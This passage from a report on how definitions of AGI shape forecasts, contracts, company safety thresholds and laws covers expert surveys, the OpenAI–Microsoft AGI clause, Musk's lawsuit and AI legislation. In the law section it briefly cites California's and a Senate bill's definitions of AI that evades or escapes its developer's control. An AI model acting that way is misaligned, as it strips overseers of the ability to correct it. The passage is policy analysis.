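The last figure looks too high for the United States. Even if everyone in the 37 per cent of American jobs that can be done from home moved to physical work, the number of people doing physical work would rise by less than 60 per cent. The threefold gain from better management is harder to check, and it accounts for much of the difference from Epoch AI's pessimistic case, in which output levels off at 1.5 times what it is today.

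Growth could be much faster once robots needed no human help. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from all the others, to work out how quickly the whole system could copy itself if labour were free. For example, if $100 worth of machines and factories could produce another $100 worth each year after repairs, the stock would double annually. According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, the result holds up under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

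Binder's figure applies to an economy that has already reached the broadest threshold. It is a reason to expect enormous changes afterwards, but it is little evidence of how long after the automation of AI research the economy would reach that threshold.

The wait also depends on the definition. Working robot prototypes would be enough to meet the definition of full automation of labour, but self-sufficient AI would also require companies to build the robots in large numbers.

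### Why the forecasters disagree

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about the software loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes it as a process in which better AI keeps extracting more progress from a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data, by many orders of magnitude, before it stops. He gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

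Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he looked back at a 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Cotra and said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. That is a reason to move somewhat towards Kokotajlo's view, but mathematics needs no large experiments, so it doesn't test Erdil's main doubt.

Cotra and the AI Futures Project give more weight to the speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra argues that if AI keeps making researchers faster, and they keep improving the AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI could go from replacing the best AI researchers to outperforming experts in nearly every cognitive task before the end of 2027. The speed-up shows that AI is already contributing to its own progress, but Anthropic's computing power was growing over the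 same period, and the software loop is supposed to work without more chips.

The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues for a long gap between AI beginning to improve itself and a software explosion. It assumes that the explosion needs unpredictable breakthroughs, which might take centuries at today's pace of building models but only months once companies could build each model a thousand times faster. The post expects the breakthroughs by 2050 at the latest. This timeline depends heavily on how rare the breakthroughs are, which nobody has measured.

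Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the fast camp about what happens outside the laboratory. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. But they don't treat delays from steps such as clinical trials as fixed, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators would have to change.

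Their view allows AI to cross the thresholds in rapid succession if these measure only what AI can do, but not if they depend on how AI is used, as self-sufficiency does. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, which is a reason to doubt that success in AI research would carry over to other work.

### What to watch for in 2027 and 2028

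Several observations over the next year or two would help to show who is right.

| Observation | Result that favours a short gap | Result that favours a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up progress at the leading company | It keeps rising although chip supplies grow no faster than before | It levels off near today's value although the models improve |
| Computing power needed to match an older model | It falls faster as AI does more of the research | It falls at the old rate |
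| Small experiments | They reliably predict what works in the largest models | Companies still have to test ideas at full scale |
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Expert reviewers begin to accept the papers | Reviewers keep rejecting them |
| Jobs such as video editing | AI learns them without new data from experts | AI improves only where companies collect such data |

The row on older models may be the most informative. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Companies hold most of the necessary data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it, including how they divide their research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers.

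Some impressive results would be poor evidence for either side. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A laundry-folding robot would therefore not be a reason to abandon his view.

Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Even if the explosion happens, it will be weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's view than it might seem. Someone who finds the two equally credible today would then favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't happen, they would favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1, or by less if AI companies have deliberately slowed down, since Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that they won't.

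## How far the choice of definition moves a forecast

In October 2023, AI researchers gave 2047 as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates are 69 years apart, although the two events sound almost the same.

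### The survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. The question about HLMI was answered by 1,714 of them, and the one about FAOL by 774. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, which Grace and colleagues turned into a curve. They then averaged the curves for each question. The average reaches 50 per cent in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

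Questions were randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain the gap. Earlier surveys found a similar gap.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

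In 2023, the choice of question moved the 10 per cent date by only ten years, so a government preparing in case AGI comes early would learn much the same from either question.

Jobs are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. At least part of the gap must therefore be a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question presents an event rather than by the event itself. Other answers in the survey conflict in the same way. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but only 24 years to do *every* task. They also expected HLMI to arrive before AI could replace AI researchers.

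Some of the gap could still come from a real difference in what people had in mind, such as physical work in the FAOL question. The FAOL group's answers to another question are some evidence against this. Asked to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91), followed by jobs in the sciences (77), and no manual trade was among the top five categories. But they had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of computing jobs.

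The gap may also come from people confusing feasibility with adoption, which is an easy mistake. Even Sarma and colleagues make it in their review of AGI forecasts, where they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

The format of the answer changes the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years' time. The 50 per cent date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

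These forecasts are now out of date. The respondents had not seen the models of 2024 to 2026, and AI solved one of those famous mathematics problems within three years. Only 7.6 per cent had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive, which may help explain why the wording affected them so much. The survey is still good evidence of how much a question's wording can change the answer.

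### A newer panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their views from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

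The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40 per cent, and the chance by 2065, the experts' 75 per cent date, is 60 per cent. Without the assumption, their even-odds date is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s, but only roughly, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

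The institute also summarises its definition in a footnote as a system that exceeds "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast a harder event than it did.

The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. By METR's measure, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability on 20 April took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

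*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. These underestimates are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, although people can be too pessimistic about benchmarks and still be right about whole jobs.

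Some surveys use the same label for different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI from an online survey in 2025, 17 years earlier than the 2047 in Grace and colleagues' survey. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because the online survey defined HLMI as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work. The participants were different too. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most of the 421 came through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest, and they tended to expect powerful AI fairly soon.

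### When one forecaster dates several events

A better way to isolate the effect of a definition is to compare one forecaster's dates for different events. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of early 2032 for Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was about three years later, around the start of 2035.

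By November, the project's dates for research and for all cognitive work were probably closer than that. Lifland and colleagues all thought that Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI, would likely arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. How much the definition matters depends on what a forecaster expects to happen after AI research is automated. These forecasters expect automated research to speed up progress towards everything else, so their two dates are close. Someone who expects AI to move slowly from research to law and medicine would put the dates many years apart.

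The choice of method can also move a forecast for a single definition by more than a year. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR using several simple extrapolations and an adjusted version of their main model. The adjusted model gave a median of February 2027 when fitted only to METR's estimate of the current speed-up. Extrapolating the productivity gains reported by AI company staff gave mid-2028.

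Their wording for TED-AI also varies slightly. The November forecast describes it in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI that is better than top experts at "virtually all tasks". The second description omits the word "cognitive", so it would also include physical work such as plumbing.

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Such AI requires robots that can maintain power stations and chip factories, yet Cotra's ten-year date, early 2036, is well before the LEAP experts expect AI that can do only non-physical work.

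Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind together but use different standards for AGI. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. On 25 November, Legg provisionally gave minimal AGI a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that he expected AGI by this standard within two to three years.

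In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives dates only for the narrowest threshold, fully automated AI research. He would be "shocked" to see it in 2026, but finds it "imaginable" in 2027 and "plausible" in 2028 if current trends continue. These words are hard to compare with a probability, and no outcome in 2027 could show that "imaginable" was wrong.

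| Threshold | Event | Forecaster | Date made | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research (coding only) | AC | Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| AI research | Fully automated AI research | Wiblin | July 2026 | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| AI research | SAR | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Cognitive work | Minimal AGI | Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
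| Cognitive work | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis | October 2026 | Within two to three years |
| Cognitive work | TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cognitive work | Better than people at every cognitive task | Participants in the online survey | 2025 | Median of 2030 |
| Cognitive work | LEAP's definition of AGI | Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |
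| All work | Self-sufficient AI | Cotra | January 2026 | More likely than not within ten years |
| All work | HLMI | Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| All work | FAOL | Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 50% by 2116 |

None of these forecasts covers non-embodied science as a whole. The closest question in the 2023 survey is about AI that can think up and prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. Respondents put that 22 years away, in 2045.

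### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI, one about "weakly general" AI and the other about "general" AI. Each question's resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened, require a single system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a chat, at the level of the silver Loebner Prize | Pass for human for two hours with determined questioners, using text, images and audio |
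| Understanding and knowledge | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam called MMLU |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat three-quarters of students on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Put together a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

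In October 2022, the median forecasts were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI, so the harder tests added 12 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for questions like these have since moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for questions that include robotics.

Neither set of tests shows that AI can do a job. A system could talk convincingly, answer exam questions, write short programs and build the model car, but still be unable to run a project for three months or learn from its mistakes at work. The car tests only one kind of physical skill, and a robot that can fit small parts together at a table may be unable to work on a roof. The criteria also set no limit on what the system can cost.

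A very capable system could also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. Models trained on much of the internet have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so they might break the rule on training data however good they are at mathematics. The Loebner Prize has not been held since 2019, so someone would have to judge what would have won it. Precise criteria make a question easier to settle, but over the years they can stop matching what people wanted to know.

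### What makes a good forecasting question

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, makes nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. The report usually scores its predictions carefully. It counted two of its ten predictions from the year before as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

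A good forecasting question is about an event that outsiders can verify, that happens early enough to act on, and that is close to what people care about. Few events do well on all three. METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete is public and gives early warning, but is hard to relate to anything people care about. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what task length would correspond to AC, or whether any finite length would.

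Self-sufficient AI, by contrast, is directly relevant to whether AI could outlive us, but it comes late. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell whether it has arrived. AI would be doing most of the research and robots much of the physical work, but a few people would still have jobs, and it would be unclear whether the machines could manage without them.

Question writers can work around a vague definition by letting people decide when it has been met. LEAP relies on a majority of its panel. An earlier tournament, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, relied on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance that he would do so by 2030 and a 20.5 per cent chance by 2050. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology. If a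 LEAP member expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it, that member should answer 2040.

Another difficulty arises when a question combines several achievements. In the "rapid progress" scenario in *Introducing LEAP*, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. If AI did all of this except cure cancer, people could reasonably disagree about whether the scenario had come true.

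The four thresholds have different strengths as forecasting questions. The ratings below are judgements and depend on what a forecast is for.

| Threshold | Can outsiders verify it? | Is it early enough to act on? | Is it close to what people care about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Poor, because most of the evidence is inside companies | Good | Good for the risk of runaway progress, poor for jobs |
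| Non-embodied science | Mixed, because proofs are easy to check but the importance of a discovery is not | Fair | Good for medicine and weapons |
| Cognitive work | Poor, because nobody has a complete list of tasks | Fair for jobs, probably too late for runaway progress | Good for jobs and economic power |
| All work | Good if machines are already doing the work, poor if they only need to be able to | Poor | Good for whether the economy still needs people |

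The AI research definition has the strongest case as an early warning. For the other three, asking about a series of events may be more useful than asking about a single date. A forecaster who expects AC in 2028 and TED-AI in 2029 is predicting a very different future from one who expects them in 2028 and 2040, but both would give the same answer to a question about AC alone.

A forecasting question also needs clear assumptions. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and the HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption. If governments imposed a long pause in early 2027 and SAR didn't arrive that year, the forecast wouldn't be wrong, because its condition wouldn't have been met. But someone using it to plan would also need to know how likely a pause was.

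### Disagreements about words and about AI

Two forecasters can find out how much of their disagreement comes from definitions by each giving a date for the other's event. Suppose one defines AGI as automated AI research and expects it in 2029, while the other defines it as AI that can do all cognitive work and expects it in 2045. When asked about the other's event, the first expects AI to do all cognitive work by 2040, and the second expects automated AI research by 2031. They disagree by two years about AI research and five years about cognitive work, so most of the 16-year gap came from their definitions.

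The gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the LEAP experts' must come mostly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, rather than from their definitions. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its median dates for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half, which put Lifland's at around the middle of 2033. The LEAP experts, who answered over the following weeks, gave 2050 even on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. TED-AI has to equal the very best professionals, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile, so this difference should have made Lifland's date the later one. LEAP's conditions on cost, commercial release and a majority vote might delay its date by a few years, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of about 17 years.

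Close colleagues disagree too. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AC was two years earlier than Lifland's, though they work at the same organisation and use the same definition and forecasting model. Sarma and colleagues find such disagreement common among people with similar training who look at the same data.

Wiblin lists four questions that could explain such disagreements:

- How many of a researcher's skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?
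- Do today's models lack an essential ability, such as original insight, that is hard to train?
- How much does training on tasks with checkable answers help with other work?
- Would a shortage of computing power hold automated researchers back?

A better definition of AGI would not answer any of these, but evidence from real work could help with the third. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business, put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas, arranged the electricity supply and sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. It also ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. By July 2026, when Wiblin described the experiment, AI had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at this kind of work. If AI-run businesses like this began to make a profit and compete with those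 run by people, Wiblin would take that as strong evidence that AGI was close.

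## What each definition does in contracts, company commitments and law

A vague definition of AGI can cost someone money or delay a precaution when a contract or safety policy depends on it. From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the arrangement from that announcement to its end. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the idea was that Microsoft could profit freely from everything short of AGI, but AGI itself would be too important for one company to own.

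Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording is almost identical to that of OpenAI's Charter, so it has the same uncertainty about what "most" means.

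Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could resolve that uncertainty by deciding when it had reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reports, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early. A declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from making one. Fortune's summary of OpenAI's definition also changes the threshold. It refers only to "cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical labour, and it counts matching a person as enough.

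In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test. The Information reported the following year that they would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on how this test fitted with the older definition, which required a system to outperform people at most valuable work. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition that a system would also have to meet, which could delay the point at which AGI counts as achieved. Huxiu describes it as a second trigger that could end Microsoft's exclusive rights by itself, which could bring that point forward.

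Profit is easier to measure than ability, but it doesn't show how much a system can do. A system that only placed advertisements could make $100 billion if it had no competitors. One that could do every job in the world might never make that much if rivals sold equally good systems at cost. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, also find it unclear what it means for AGI to "generate" a profit. If ordinary income from OpenAI's products counts, they argue, the test amounts to a period in which Microsoft can benefit. That period could have been long, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But the reported wording required only the *ability* to generate the profits, and the companies could have argued about whether a sales forecast was enough to prove that ability.

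When OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't name the panel's members or describe the test they would use. In a joint statement on Microsoft's website on 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged, but they signed new terms two months later.

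| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Whether that licence is exclusive | Yes, until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to OpenAI through other cloud companies | Limited until AGI | OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud |
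| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Microsoft's April announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison infers from this that the clause no longer applies. Brockman confirmed this at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, saying that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

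If the October terms had still applied when OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era", a formal declaration of AGI, verified by the panel, could have ended the revenue share more than four years before the date now agreed. Microsoft would therefore have had a strong reason to argue that Astra wasn't AGI. Under the April terms, the slogan had no financial consequences for either company. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from this sequence, which seems right, because companies have many commercial reasons to prefer fixed dates.

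Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that a contractual threshold changes incentives even when the technology stays the same, and can reward delay, ambiguity and shifting definitions. Fixed dates avoid this problem and anyone can check them, but they give up the clause's original purpose. The October terms had already extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI, and the April terms don't distinguish between models built before and after it. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, nothing in the announced terms would prevent Microsoft from using it.

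### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, wanted a court to apply the clause. In February 2024, his *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. Its evidence included GPT-4's exam results: the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate school admissions test, and 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. It also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

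This evidence falls well short of showing that GPT-4 met the definition in the 2019 contract. A lawyer's work involves much more than passing the bar exam, and law is only a small part of the economy. Musk's complaint relied on a looser definition of AGI, a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which GPT-4 fit much better.

Musk also objected to who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to his complaint, that decision belonged to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, most of whose members resigned after they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Musk alleged that Altman had hand-picked their replacements and that they lacked the expertise to judge the question independently. Even if the allegation was unfair to the new members, a company's own board is a poor choice to make this decision when the company's income depends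 on it.

Musk filed a second *Complaint* in federal court that August. He asked the court, if it accepted that Microsoft's licence was valid, to rule that GPT-4, two of its successors and OpenAI's other "next generation large language models" were AGI. To grant this request, a judge would have had to choose a definition of AGI and apply it to a real system.

The court never decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. The Information reported during the trial in May 2026 that AGI was "ever-present" but had "eluded direct discussion". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reassured the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, because the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Fortune (2026) reports that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims,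 so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises either.

### Company thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies also make commitments that depend on what their models can do, and here the company usually decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

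- It observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in the registration document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

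Cotra's reading is reasonable, but Anthropic could dispute it based on the policy's wording. METR compared the present pace with the overall pace in an earlier period, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace. Suppose a company's benchmark scores used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 points a year during the fastest sustained period. If they now rise by 20 points a year, that is twice the average pace but only about 1.7 times the fastest.

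The policy, at least in Cotra's summary, also doesn't specify how much of the acceleration AI has to cause. METR's guess of about 80 per cent implies that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if it has to cause all of it.

On the other hand, Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and AI only has to be a *plausible* cause. These are sensible choices for a threshold meant to give early warning. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so a policy requiring proof of a doubling might not apply until long after one had happened.

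Anthropic made the statement to investors. A company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so it has a reason to mention the threshold early. Anthropic's safety policy creates the opposite incentive if meeting the threshold would bring extra work or delay.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds. The table lists the thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) next to Anthropic's.

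| Company | Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI | High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
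| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI makes progress "substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold. It would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's critical level, and whether it met Google DeepMind's acceleration level would depend on what "substantially" means. Google DeepMind's automation level and OpenAI's superhuman researcher are closest to the definition of AGI as the automation of AI research. A company could reach any of the other thresholds while people still did essential parts of the research.

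The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares the pace of progress with 2024, a fixed baseline, whereas a baseline of "historical rates" can rise as accelerated years become part of the history. If progress sped up by 30 per cent a year, after three years it would be 2.2 times as fast as at the start but only 1.3 times as fast as the year before. A company that compared each year with the last might never report a substantial acceleration.

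OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they will "define what that means" at that point. Leaving the definition open does little harm in a research goal, but a safety commitment would hardly bind the company if it could choose the meaning afterwards.

Sarma and colleagues want companies to track the automation of their own research with standardised measures, because companies can see it far more reliably than outsiders can. The researchers expect each company to be reluctant to go first because of competition and worries about regulation and reputation. They propose either a joint voluntary commitment by the industry or an information-sharing agreement that governments help to arrange.

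### What laws use instead of AGI

Most laws on advanced AI don't use the term AGI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models, which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is much less demanding than any of the four thresholds, because a model doesn't have to match people at any of those tasks. The Act has stricter rules for models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

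California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times as many. It doesn't define AGI either. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which is where automated AI research would probably appear first.

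Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. OpenAI and Microsoft also used it in their October 2025 contract. Until OpenAI declared AGI, any model that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI would be subject to compute thresholds.

The disadvantage is that the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028. California's law would no longer cover it, and the EU's presumption would stop covering it in 2029, when it would take about 6 × 10²⁴. Governments can lower the thresholds, and California's law provides for annual recommendations on whether to update its definitions. But a training threshold would still miss a company that sped up its research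 by running many more copies of a model it already had.

Rules based on specific dangerous abilities follow the risk more closely. METR notes in its briefing on AGI that weaker systems could already pose many of the same dangers to a lesser degree. Its example is OpenAI's tests of o1 on biological and chemical weapons, in which evaluators preferred the model's plans to those of experts 72 per cent of the time. That 2024 model was far from able to do all cognitive work, so a law that applied only to AGI would not have covered it. However, rules of this type require someone to anticipate each dangerous ability and develop a test for it.

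A few American legal texts mention AGI or superintelligence. The defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for advanced AI, including AGI. The term's vagueness does little harm in that act, because the act doesn't give or take away any company's rights when AGI arrives.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence roughly as AI that can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Despite the name, a system that only matched people could qualify, so the definition is close to the cognitive-work threshold, with "most" in place of "all". The part about self-modification resembles the AI research threshold,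 but an AI might alter its own code without being able to run a research programme.

A law aimed directly at AI research automation would need to define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation requires, two questions Lorica raises about regulating AI companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observable triggers for governments to reconsider their plans. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and the other is AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research.

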